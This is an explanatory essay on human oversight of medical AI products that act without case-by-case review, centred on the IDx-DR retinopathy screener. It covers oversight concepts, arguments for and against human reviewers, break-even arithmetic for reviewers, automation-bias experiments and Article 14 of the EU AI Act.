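# Human oversight of AI products that run unsupervised after certification

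## Certification, supervision and what makes oversight effective

IDx-DR is a computer program that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can lead to loss of sight. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice take two photographs of each of the patient's eyes and send them to the maker's server. If the pictures are good enough, the server returns one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in twelve months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the product in April 2018. UPI (2018) reported that it was the first device the agency had approved to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result.

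The FDA based its decision mainly on a trial at ten primary care sites, described in Innolitics' online record of the device, *IDx-DR*. The maker enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and could fully analyse 819 of them. Specialist readers, working from separate and better photographs, found more than mild retinopathy in 198. IDx-DR detected 173 of those, or 87.4 per cent, against a threshold of 85 per cent fixed in advance. It missed the other 25. In a doctor's practice, no specialist reader is there to catch such misses, so a patient with a false negative goes home with advice to come back in a year.

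Certification assesses a product at one moment and under stated conditions, while supervision catches problems that arise later, such as an unusual patient, an ageing camera or a software update with a side effect. A maker who wants a product to run unsupervised therefore has to show that the evidence behind the certificate already covers the problems a supervisor would have caught, or that somebody else will catch them.

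### The basic terms

Certification is a formal approval or declaration, made before a product is sold or used, that the product meets set requirements. It may come from a public authority, as it did here from the FDA, from an independent body, or in some cases from the maker itself.

The intended purpose is the use for which the maker supplies the product. IDx-DR is intended to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA's decision includes an explicit warning that this does not cover glaucoma, another eye disease for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. The operating conditions are the places, users, inputs and circumstances for which the product was approved. Engineers who build automated vehicles call them the operational design domain. IDx-DR may analyse pictures from only one camera model,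 the Topcon NW400. A certificate is not evidence of how well a product works outside its operating conditions.

A certificate also applies to a particular version of a product. The maker of IDx-DR had to write a protocol stating how large a software change would require a new submission to the FDA, and Innolitics lists a separate June 2022 clearance for version 2.3.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In the Act's terms, the company IDx, which knows how the software works, would be the provider, and the doctor's practice, which knows the patients, would be the deployer.

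Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system in use. People often describe its various forms by where a human stands in relation to a "loop".

| Form | What the person does | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Checks each output before it takes effect | Human in the loop |
| Continuous supervision | Watches the whole time the system runs, ready to step in | Human on the loop |
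| On-call supervision | Does not watch, but must respond when the system or an alarm asks | On the loop or out of it, depending on the writer |
| Retrospective review | Examines outputs or records after the system has acted | Out of the loop for the single case; in command if the reviewer can change or end the use |

Autonomous use means that a product's outputs take effect without case-by-case review or continuous supervision. Examples include IDx-DR, a driverless car, and the skin-cancer tool DERM when it discharges patients by itself. Autonomous use can still be combined with on-call supervision and retrospective review.

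The labels for human oversight are not fully settled. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended three: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The group defined human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). A person can have that capability and never use it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the AI Act from In Principle, uses the same label to mean that the process cannot finish without a person's conscious involvement. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean either.

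### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person's oversight role by its causal effect on decisions rather than by the person's position. The role is constitutive, or a gate, if the system would not produce any decision unless the person acted. It is corrective, or a switch, if the system would decide anyway but the person can prevent, change or override the outcome.

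A well-known scale of levels of automation illustrates the difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto. At level five, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Level six is only one step further towards machine authority on the scale, but the causal difference is one of kind, because a human who is asleep blocks the decision at level five and lets it through at level six.

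A person who can intervene in a system may do so at different times. She may act before an output takes effect, which Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight. This includes both continuous supervision and a reviewer releasing decisions in weekly batches. She may act afterwards (asynchronous) by changing how the system treats later cases, as in retrospective review, which can protect later patients but not the one whose case is reviewed. Or she may set limits in advance and revise them with experience, which they call anticipatory. For example, emergency braking in a car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust the distance at which it triggers still has some control over it.

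The classification of IDx-DR depends on where one takes the process to begin and end, a difficulty that Baum and Laux acknowledge for every system. Somebody has to take the photographs, so the operator is a gate for the examination as a whole. But nobody has to judge the retina between the photographs and the result. A doctor who distrusts a negative result and refers the patient anyway is using a switch.

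Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. This role lies outside the process. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case is a required step in the process, and if he clicks without thinking, he isn't overseeing anything. When one person has both roles, she is checking work she took part in, and Baum and Laux recommend adding a second, independent overseer or an interface that shows where her judgement departs from an outside benchmark.

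Some of this argument is true by definition. A careful reviewer whose signature is mandatory does reduce risk, and Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. On Baum and Laux's account, such reviewers have two roles at once. The dispute matters little for products in autonomous use, because they no longer need a reviewer's signature. The remaining question is whether anyone can stop them and knows when to do so.

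### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of her situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives an overseer no causal power, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections. The doctor who receives an IDx-DR result cannot alter the software, but she has causal power over its effects because she can retest a patient or refer one whom the software has cleared.

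The weak point in overseeing IDx-DR is the overseer's knowledge. Epistemic access requires an overseer to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that averts it. IDx-DR is meant for people who lack that knowledge about retinas. *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, notes that health care providers not normally involved in eye care can use it. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before, and their four hours of training taught them to take pictures, improve them and send them off. Someone with that training can recognise a blurred picture but not a wrong negative result. A doctor may have other grounds for suspicion, such as a patient who complains of failing sight, though the trial enrolled only people without symptoms. The practice can offer the screening because nobody there has to read the image, and for the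 same reason nobody there is likely to notice an error in the reading.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders. Nobody has to watch IDx-DR, so the likelier problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which grows when a system is reliable. After several hundred unremarkable results, a doctor may stop thinking about them.

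The overseer must also want to reduce the risk, and other duties can conflict with that. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who is supposed to catch unfair rejections by a hiring system but also to invite only the best candidates. A similar conflict arises when IDx-DR returns no result. The FDA's decision calls for an immediate retest or a referral, since the failure may itself be a sign of cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy, but staff at a busy practice have a reason to skip both if they want to finish the day's list.

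On this account, causal power, knowledge and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A doctor who had no means of recognising a false negative is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even if she was named as the overseer. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

Their proposal is conceptual. All four conditions come in degrees, and they leave open how much of each is enough for a given product. They also say that settling which measures strengthen which condition will take considerable empirical research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, adopts the four conditions and adds advice for interface designers. It suggests, for example, that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions if their work is motivating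 and satisfying, though no designer can rule out ill will.

### Control without an operator

Meaningful human control, an older idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, applies to the whole system rather than to one overseer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons bear on, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A retinal program that responded to some quirk of the camera instead of to disease would fail in the same way, and restricting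 IDx-DR to one camera model gives some protection against this. The tracing condition requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A missed case of retinopathy would be traced more readily to the designers, or to whoever chose the product for the practice, than to the assistant who operated the camera.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Sterz and colleagues that a person's mere presence contributes little to control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, for example, is not in control. But for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, so a product can be under meaningful human control while no one is attending to it, whereas Sterz and colleagues require a person who can step in. A certificate can be good evidence that a product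 tracks these reasons under the conditions in which it was tested, but it does not provide a person who notices when those conditions have changed.

### Overseers at several levels

The person who oversees an AI product need not be its user. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as work that someone must deliberately assign, usually to several people and often across several organisations. They distinguish three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases together and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how people work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

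One of their worked cases is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A pump adjusts the background dose using readings from a glucose sensor, often while the user sleeps. The user, or the parent of a child, answers alarms, compares the readings with physical symptoms and can switch to manual control. Clinicians review the accumulated data and change the settings, and the manufacturer's engineers and data scientists analyse performance patterns and refine the software. The engineers cannot step in to prevent an overdose on a particular night, and the user cannot detect a fault that shows only across many pumps.

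With IDx-DR, the user can repeat a failed photograph and refer a patient. The practice, as deployer, can count how often the product returns no result and how many of its referrals the eye specialists confirm, and it can stop using the product. Those counts would reveal false alarms but not missed disease, because no specialist examines patients the software has cleared. To find missed disease, somebody would have to give a sample of negative cases to expert readers, as the trial did. Only the maker can then correct the algorithm.

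Adding levels of oversight does not by itself add safety. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. The levels also depend on information from one another, and a missed diagnosis may never be reported to any of them, least of all to the regulator, which is furthest from the patient. The FDA's *TPLC* page, which follows this type of device over its life and covers three manufacturers, lists a single adverse event report, from 2025. It concerns glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye, which IDx-DR does not screen for. Having only one report may mean that the devices do very little harm, or that a patient who loses sight a few years after a negative result, and the doctor who then treats her, seldom connect the two.

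## Deciding whether a person must check each case

An eye specialist could catch cases that IDx-DR misses by reading every photograph before the patient hears the result, but this would bring back the wait for a specialist that the maker set out to remove. Doctors' organisations, makers and academics disagree about whether the extra check justifies the wait. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about how often a reviewer corrects the product's errors and how often she replaces its correct results with wrong ones, which anyone with enough cases can measure.

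### The case for a reviewer

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets the strictest rule. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a similar policy in June 2026. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

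The European Medical Students' Association (EMSA) opposes proposed changes to the EU's AI Act that would end mandatory human oversight of medical AI, because it believes "the precautionary principle should always be applied in medicine". Under that principle, anyone who wants to remove a safeguard has to show that patients will be no worse off.

Accuracy is another argument for having a person check each case. A clinician can weigh a product's inputs against everything else she knows about the patient, which the product cannot do. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a 2026 paper on diabetes care, names this situational awareness among the reasons why AI cannot yet replace clinicians. Products may also perform worse away from the sites where their makers tested them. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked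 the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology, citing published research in which such algorithms often performed poorly across varied patient populations, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reported. In an informal poll around RSNA's 2025 meeting, described in the society's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4 per cent of respondents agreed with the radiologist Warren Gefter that current models are not good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely alone.

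Members of the public mostly want a check too. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a Censuswide survey of 8,000 people in the UK. Half were told that staff would check the AI's decisions, and half that nobody was meant to. Support was markedly lower in the second group, especially for diagnosis and treatment. When respondents had to choose, 70 per cent preferred a human check to getting test results as quickly as possible. In December 2025, Ipsos polled 2,214 adults and found that acceptance fell for every use when the question removed human oversight. The UK government published that polling for its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), received 761 responses to its call for evidence on AI in healthcare, and the companies that responded supported human-in-the-loop safeguards.

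Poll answers may reflect unfamiliarity with the subject, so it matters that people keep these views after discussing it. In spring 2026 Ipsos ran workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff (*New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*). Participants heard from experts and worked through real examples. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that they still regarded accuracy and human oversight as essential.

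It is less clear what people would choose if the check made the results worse. The Health Foundation asked people to weigh a human check against speed, not accuracy, and most respondents presumably assumed the check would work. The closest evidence is from King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 adults. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 55 per cent wanted a second doctor to review the case, and only 7 per cent would follow the AI because it might be more accurate. Either the others doubted that the AI would be more accurate, or they want something besides accuracy from a doctor.

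### The case for leaving the reviewer out

Michael Abramoff, the ophthalmologist behind IDx-DR, does not want a clinician in the process. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI in healthcare as systems that make clinical decisions "without human oversight", with the creator assuming medical liability. They expect it to reduce physicians' workload, widen access and lower costs.

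The access argument is the strongest of these. In the AMA's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, an older profile, Abramoff cited studies in which only 15 to 50 per cent of patients who needed an examination for diabetic retinopathy were getting one. The article gives a price of $220 for screening by a specialist and $30 to $50 for IDx-DR. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on software for the same disease, cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), which Abramoff co-authored, studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that autonomous screening was associated with more at-risk patients going on to eye care. This evidence does not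 show how the product alone compares with the same product plus a remote specialist, who could read the photographs the same evening.

Saurabh Jha, the radiologist who opposed Gefter in the chest X-ray debate, argued in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that an X-ray is like a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist rechecks. He accepted that radiologists should be in the loop, but not for every X-ray. The comparison is imperfect because a blood analyser measures one defined quantity, while a chest X-ray may show many conditions, including some that an AI product's makers never trained it to find.

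Some advocates go further and argue that a reviewer makes the results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes how that could happen. Physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impression, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. Where the AI is better at the task, such a reviewer adds "noise rather than signal". Reviewers also get tired, and people trust them less when they do. In the King's College London survey, 58 per cent would trust a doctor over AI to predict who is most at risk of a stroke, but only 45 per cent would if the doctor was at the end of a long shift.

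Even the World Medical Association accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, provided that humans remain accountable. That is hard to reconcile with a physician reviewing every output. The association does not list the tasks.

### Reviewers in name only

Other critics, who do not want AI to act alone either, object that a human check can make a weak product look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption, "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

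Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take up Green's argument and name the practice after greenwashing. Humanwashing means advertising a human in the loop to make a system look as good as possible while leaving out its drawbacks. They attribute some of the confusion to the word "loop". In robotics, a control loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, and an operator can be part of that circuit. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" merely receives information. Most deployed decision systems have no return path like the one in robotics, so "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the person sees or whether she can change anything. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on the decisions, and what evidence supports the answer.

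*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) makes the same complaint about medicine. It describes as a "fragile assumption" the idea that doctors already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. The professional bodies that want review recognise the danger. The UK government reports that at round tables for the UK's National Commission, with 117 participants from 31 organisations, speakers warned that staff under time pressure may trust AI outputs too much and that junior staff may not feel safe challenging them.

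Abramoff and Green could agree on every fact about reviewers and still reach different conclusions. If reviewers catch few errors, Abramoff can conclude that a validated product does not need them, while Green can conclude that a product that does need them should not be in use. These positions are close in practice because both rely mainly on validating the product itself. Green disagrees more deeply with EMSA, which would keep the reviewer until someone proves that review is unnecessary. Green would not count review as a safeguard without evidence that it works.

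### The break-even point

Suppose that a product catches a share *s* of the true cases and misses the rest, 1 − *s*. A reviewer looks at every result. She rescues a share *r* of the misses, but she also wrongly overturns a share *d* of the correct alarms. As a proportion of all true cases, she saves *r*(1 − *s*) and loses *d·s*. Review therefore lowers the number of misses only when

*r*(1 − *s*) > *d·s*, which is the same as *r* > *d* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

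A product that catches 95 per cent of cases will find 950 of 1,000 people with the disease and miss 50. If a reviewer overturns 1 per cent of the correct alarms, she loses 9.5 of those cases, so she must catch more than 9.5 of the 50 misses, or 19 per cent, for her review to increase the number of cases found. In general, *r*, the share of misses she catches, must exceed 19 times *d*, the share of correct alarms she overturns. This requirement gets harder to meet as the product improves, because it leaves fewer misses for her to catch and gives more correct alarms that she could overturn.

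Based on IDx-DR's trial results, a reviewer who overturned 1 per cent of the program's correct alarms would need to catch about 7 per cent of the cases it missed to keep the number of cases detected from falling. EyeArt, another program for the same disease, caught 95.7 per cent of referable cases across 30,405 screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

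| Share of true cases the product catches | Share of misses a reviewer must rescue for each 1 per cent of correct alarms she overturns |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 87.4 per cent (IDx-DR in its trial) | 6.9 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 95.7 per cent (EyeArt in England) | 22.3 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent |

If a product detects 99 per cent of true cases, a reviewer who overturns slightly more than one in a hundred of its correct alarms adds more misses than she removes, even if she catches every case the product missed.

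Measuring *r* is hard because a good product makes few errors to test a reviewer on. If reviewers had caught 5 of the 25 cases that IDx-DR missed in its trial, the observed rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 41 per cent. A reviewer who overturned 2 per cent of correct alarms would need to catch about 14 per cent of misses to offset this. That is well inside the interval, so a trial of that size could not show whether the reviewer did more good than harm.

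### Adding false alarms

A reviewer can also remove false alarms. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees what she thinks is a benign thyroid cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she is right but defers to the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she is wrong and overrides it, she delays a cancer diagnosis. Reviewers who are willing to override the tool can therefore prevent needless biopsies, but it is hard for them to prevent many without also delaying some cancer diagnoses.

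In an invented example, a screening programme tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The product flags 95 per cent of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy people. A reviewer would catch 20 per cent of the cases the product missed, but would wrongly clear 2 per cent of those it correctly flagged. She would also clear half of the healthy people it flagged, but would wrongly flag 1 per cent of the healthy people it cleared. The programme could have her review every case, only the flagged cases, or only the cleared ones.

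| What the reviewer reads | Results read | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Every result | 100,000 | 59 | 5,841 |
| Alarms only | 10,850 | 69 | 4,950 |
| Clearances only | 89,150 | 40 | 10,791 |

Full review raises the number of missed cases by nine and lowers the number of false alarms by 4,059, so it does net good as long as one miss does less harm than 451 false alarms. It would save about $890,000 in needless eye examinations at $220 each. Retinopathy that develops slowly can still be caught at the next screening, so the programme might accept the nine extra misses, though it probably would not if it were screening for a fast-growing cancer.

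Partial review is often the better design. A reviewer who reads only alarms halves the false alarms with about a ninth of the reading, but she cannot reduce misses. Reading only clearances does reduce misses, but she must read 8,915 results on average to find each missed case, because only one clearance in 1,783 is a missed case and she recognises one in five of those. At two minutes a result, that takes nearly 300 hours, if her attention holds.

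### Reviewers in experiments

The broadest evidence on how such pairs perform is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering more than a hundred studies. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, humans and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding people lowered performance where the AI outperformed them, but the combination brought an improvement where it did not. This is roughly what the formula predicts, and a product good enough for autonomous use is likely to outperform people. But an average over many tasks and older systems cannot provide the values of *r* and *d* for one certified product and the people who would review it.

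Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran an experiment that comes closer. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally zero. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the others had to commit to their own before seeing it, a technique called cognitive forcing that is supposed to counter automation bias.

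In the first block, participants were right 81 per cent of the time and would have done better by accepting every recommendation. These figures imply that *d*, here the share of all correct recommendations that participants rejected, was between 9.5 per cent (if nobody corrected the AI's single error) and about 21 per cent (if everybody did).

In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy, 58 per cent, was also their rescue rate. Cognitive forcing did not help. Those who judged first rescued 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not got worse over the four blocks, so some of them gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led doctors to doubt themselves before doubting the AI. A certificate might well have the same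 effect. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly.

Review lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points when the AI worked well and raised it from zero to 58 per cent when the AI failed completely. By a rough estimate from those two figures, review improves overall accuracy only if the product is in total failure more than about 13 per cent of the time, and nobody should certify such a product. Review would be more useful if reviewers reported the malfunction and someone then withdrew the product, but most of these reviewers noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction because they can track many cases at once.

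The study proposes two possible tests of successful oversight: the human and the AI together should outperform the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the unaided human. Participants failed the first test when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. The first test is the relevant one for a product that could otherwise run by itself.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence about certified products. The participants worked in a quiet room with no patient and no vital signs, and few were cardiologists, which may have made them worse at reviewing than people in a clinic would be. But they also met errors far more often than the reviewer of a good product would, and had no other work competing for their attention, which may have made errors easier to catch. Faults in a real product may also be subtler than the errors in the experiment, or intermittent.

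Evidence from specialists' own work in breast screening is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes two studies published a week apart in *Radiology*. In one, eye tracking showed that after a reassuring AI output, readers looked less often and for less time at cases that contained cancer. That lowers *r* among clearances, where a rescue matters most. In the other, AI assistance raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. This is a good reason to give radiologists the software, but the study compared readers with and without AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would do alone.

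Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial used AI in place of the second person who reads a mammogram and cut the human workload by 44 per cent, Medical Brief reports. The lead author, Kristina Lång, still considers it essential that a radiologist make the final diagnosis in every case, because a cancer missed by an algorithm would be "very negative for trust in the caregiver". The trial supports using fewer human readers, but it did not test whether a screening programme could do without them.

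### Weighing a particular case

Someone with decent estimates of *r* and *d* still has to judge how severely the errors would harm people and whether a later step could correct them. A false alarm from IDx-DR sends the patient to an eye specialist, who effectively reviews the result. A false clearance gets no such check for a year. In the thyroid example, by contrast, the alarm can lead to an irreversible intervention. A reviewer is most useful on whichever output can do irreversible harm, which often means checking only the alarms or only the clearances.

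Human review may be impossible when a decision is urgent, as with emergency braking, and easy when it can wait, as with a screening result that isn't needed until the next day. Waiting for review can also cause harm that the formula leaves out. If a patient goes home without an answer and never comes back for it, the review has caused a miss that appears in neither *r* nor *d*.

The quality of the evidence matters because *s* has to be the share of cases the product catches in the places where people will use it, not in the maker's best hospital. If that figure is unknown, nobody can show that a reviewer does harm, and EMSA's argument for precaution is most persuasive. But Green's point that an untested reviewer does not make up for an untested product still applies, so an organisation that keeps a reviewer as a precaution should use the time to measure how well both perform.

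A product can perform well on average but poorly for people who are scarce in the data. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues described an AI trained on recordings from people aged 21 and under. A cardiologist could infer very little from its validation accuracy about how it would perform on a patient of seventy. A product that catches 95 per cent of cases overall may catch 96 per cent in most patients but only 70 per cent in a group that makes up one case in twenty-five. To break even in that group, a reviewer needs to catch only 2.3 per cent of the product's misses for each 1 per cent of its correct alarms she overturns, compared with 19 per cent for patients overall. It can therefore make sense to review the results of one group and let the product act alone for the others, provided that someone has broken down the figures by group.

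Finally, a person may have a claim to a human decision even where it would be no more accurate. The World Medical Association holds that patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. In the King's College London survey, 58 to 63 per cent, depending on the use, wanted advance notice and the chance to opt out. Young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities made similar requests in focus groups for the National Commission, and also wanted to be able to speak to a person. Case-by-case review meets this claim rather poorly, because a specialist who confirms a result in another building has not listened to the patient or explained anything to her. It would be better to tell patients beforehand that a product will decide, and to offer a human assessment to those who want one. However, the carers warned against a two-tier system, and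 few patients will feel free to ask for a human assessment if it takes six months.

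## What general AI laws require

Whether a maker may legally leave out the human reviewer depends on the product and where people use it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed general rules. Its main duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification. The second is products, and safety components of products, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment under those laws.

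A conformity assessment is the EU procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it carries the CE mark. When an outsider must do the assessment, it is usually a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU state. Most AI medical devices that need a notified body are high-risk, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance.

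A maker cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. A diagnostic program must therefore comply with Article 14, on human oversight, whether or not a doctor approves its results.

### Article 14, clause by clause

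Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Testing before launch does not satisfy this requirement. The paragraph doesn't specify how often anyone must check a system.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A medical practice that ran IDx-DR on pictures from the wrong camera would be a plausible example of such misuse.

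Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a stop control, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a monthly expert reading of some of the cases the product has cleared. It can also do both.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the people who oversee the system. For an EU practice that used IDx-DR, these abilities might mean the following.

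| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the share of failed photographs has doubled |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Take a patient's complaint of failing sight seriously despite a negative result |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a negative result does not rule out glaucoma |
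| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refer a patient whom the software has cleared |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspend screening and send patients to a specialist |

Clauses (d) and (e) are easy to meet here, but (a) is hard because the practice cannot tell when the product has missed disease. A provider could partly address this by specifying, as a measure for the deployer, that experts review a sample of cases. How much the provider has to do is a matter of judgement, since the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

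For clause (b), the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA (2025) suggests a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to Article 14. In a test environment, the system shows a deliberate error, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the deployer checks whether the doctor notices. AESIA would keep this mode out of live use, where it could cause a real error.

Paragraph 5 adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An automatic log entry can be enough to record their checks. EU or national lawmakers can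 also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. Authorities have a particular interest in using remote identification in these fields.

### Does Article 14 forbid autonomous use?

On a strict reading, someone must be able to intervene before each output takes effect. Clause (d) supports this reading best, because it requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". If a skin-cancer tool discharges a patient immediately, nobody has a chance to disregard the result. The purpose in paragraph 2 also supports this reading, since a review next month cannot prevent harm to a patient who goes home today.

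AESIA leans towards this reading. It usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It is reluctant to accept oversight after the fact because some harm to people's rights is difficult to reverse. In one of its examples, a doctor must approve or adjust each insulin pump dose.

The strict reading would also be unworkable for the automated pumps that Gaube and colleagues describe, which change the dose while the user sleeps, because no doctor could approve every change. AESIA concedes elsewhere in the same guide that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance must be, which would make little sense if the law required the same case-by-case review of every product.

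Article 14 can also be read as requiring only that people can oversee and stop the system. Paragraph 1 requires that they "can" do so effectively, and the recital describes an overseer who decides "if, when and how to intervene", and who may therefore leave most outputs alone. Clause (b) singles out systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, which implies that other high-risk systems make decisions themselves. The reference to autonomy in paragraph 3 is weaker evidence. It shows that lawmakers expected systems to vary in autonomy, but a more autonomous system could well need more oversight.

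The more persuasive argument comes from the provisions of the Act that do require a person in every case. Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material. That prohibition would be largely redundant if Article 14 already ruled out decisions without a human in every high-risk use. Article 14(5), which forbids any action on a biometric match unless two people have confirmed it, is weaker evidence, because a defender of the strict reading can reply that it merely adds a second reviewer to the one Article 14 already requires.

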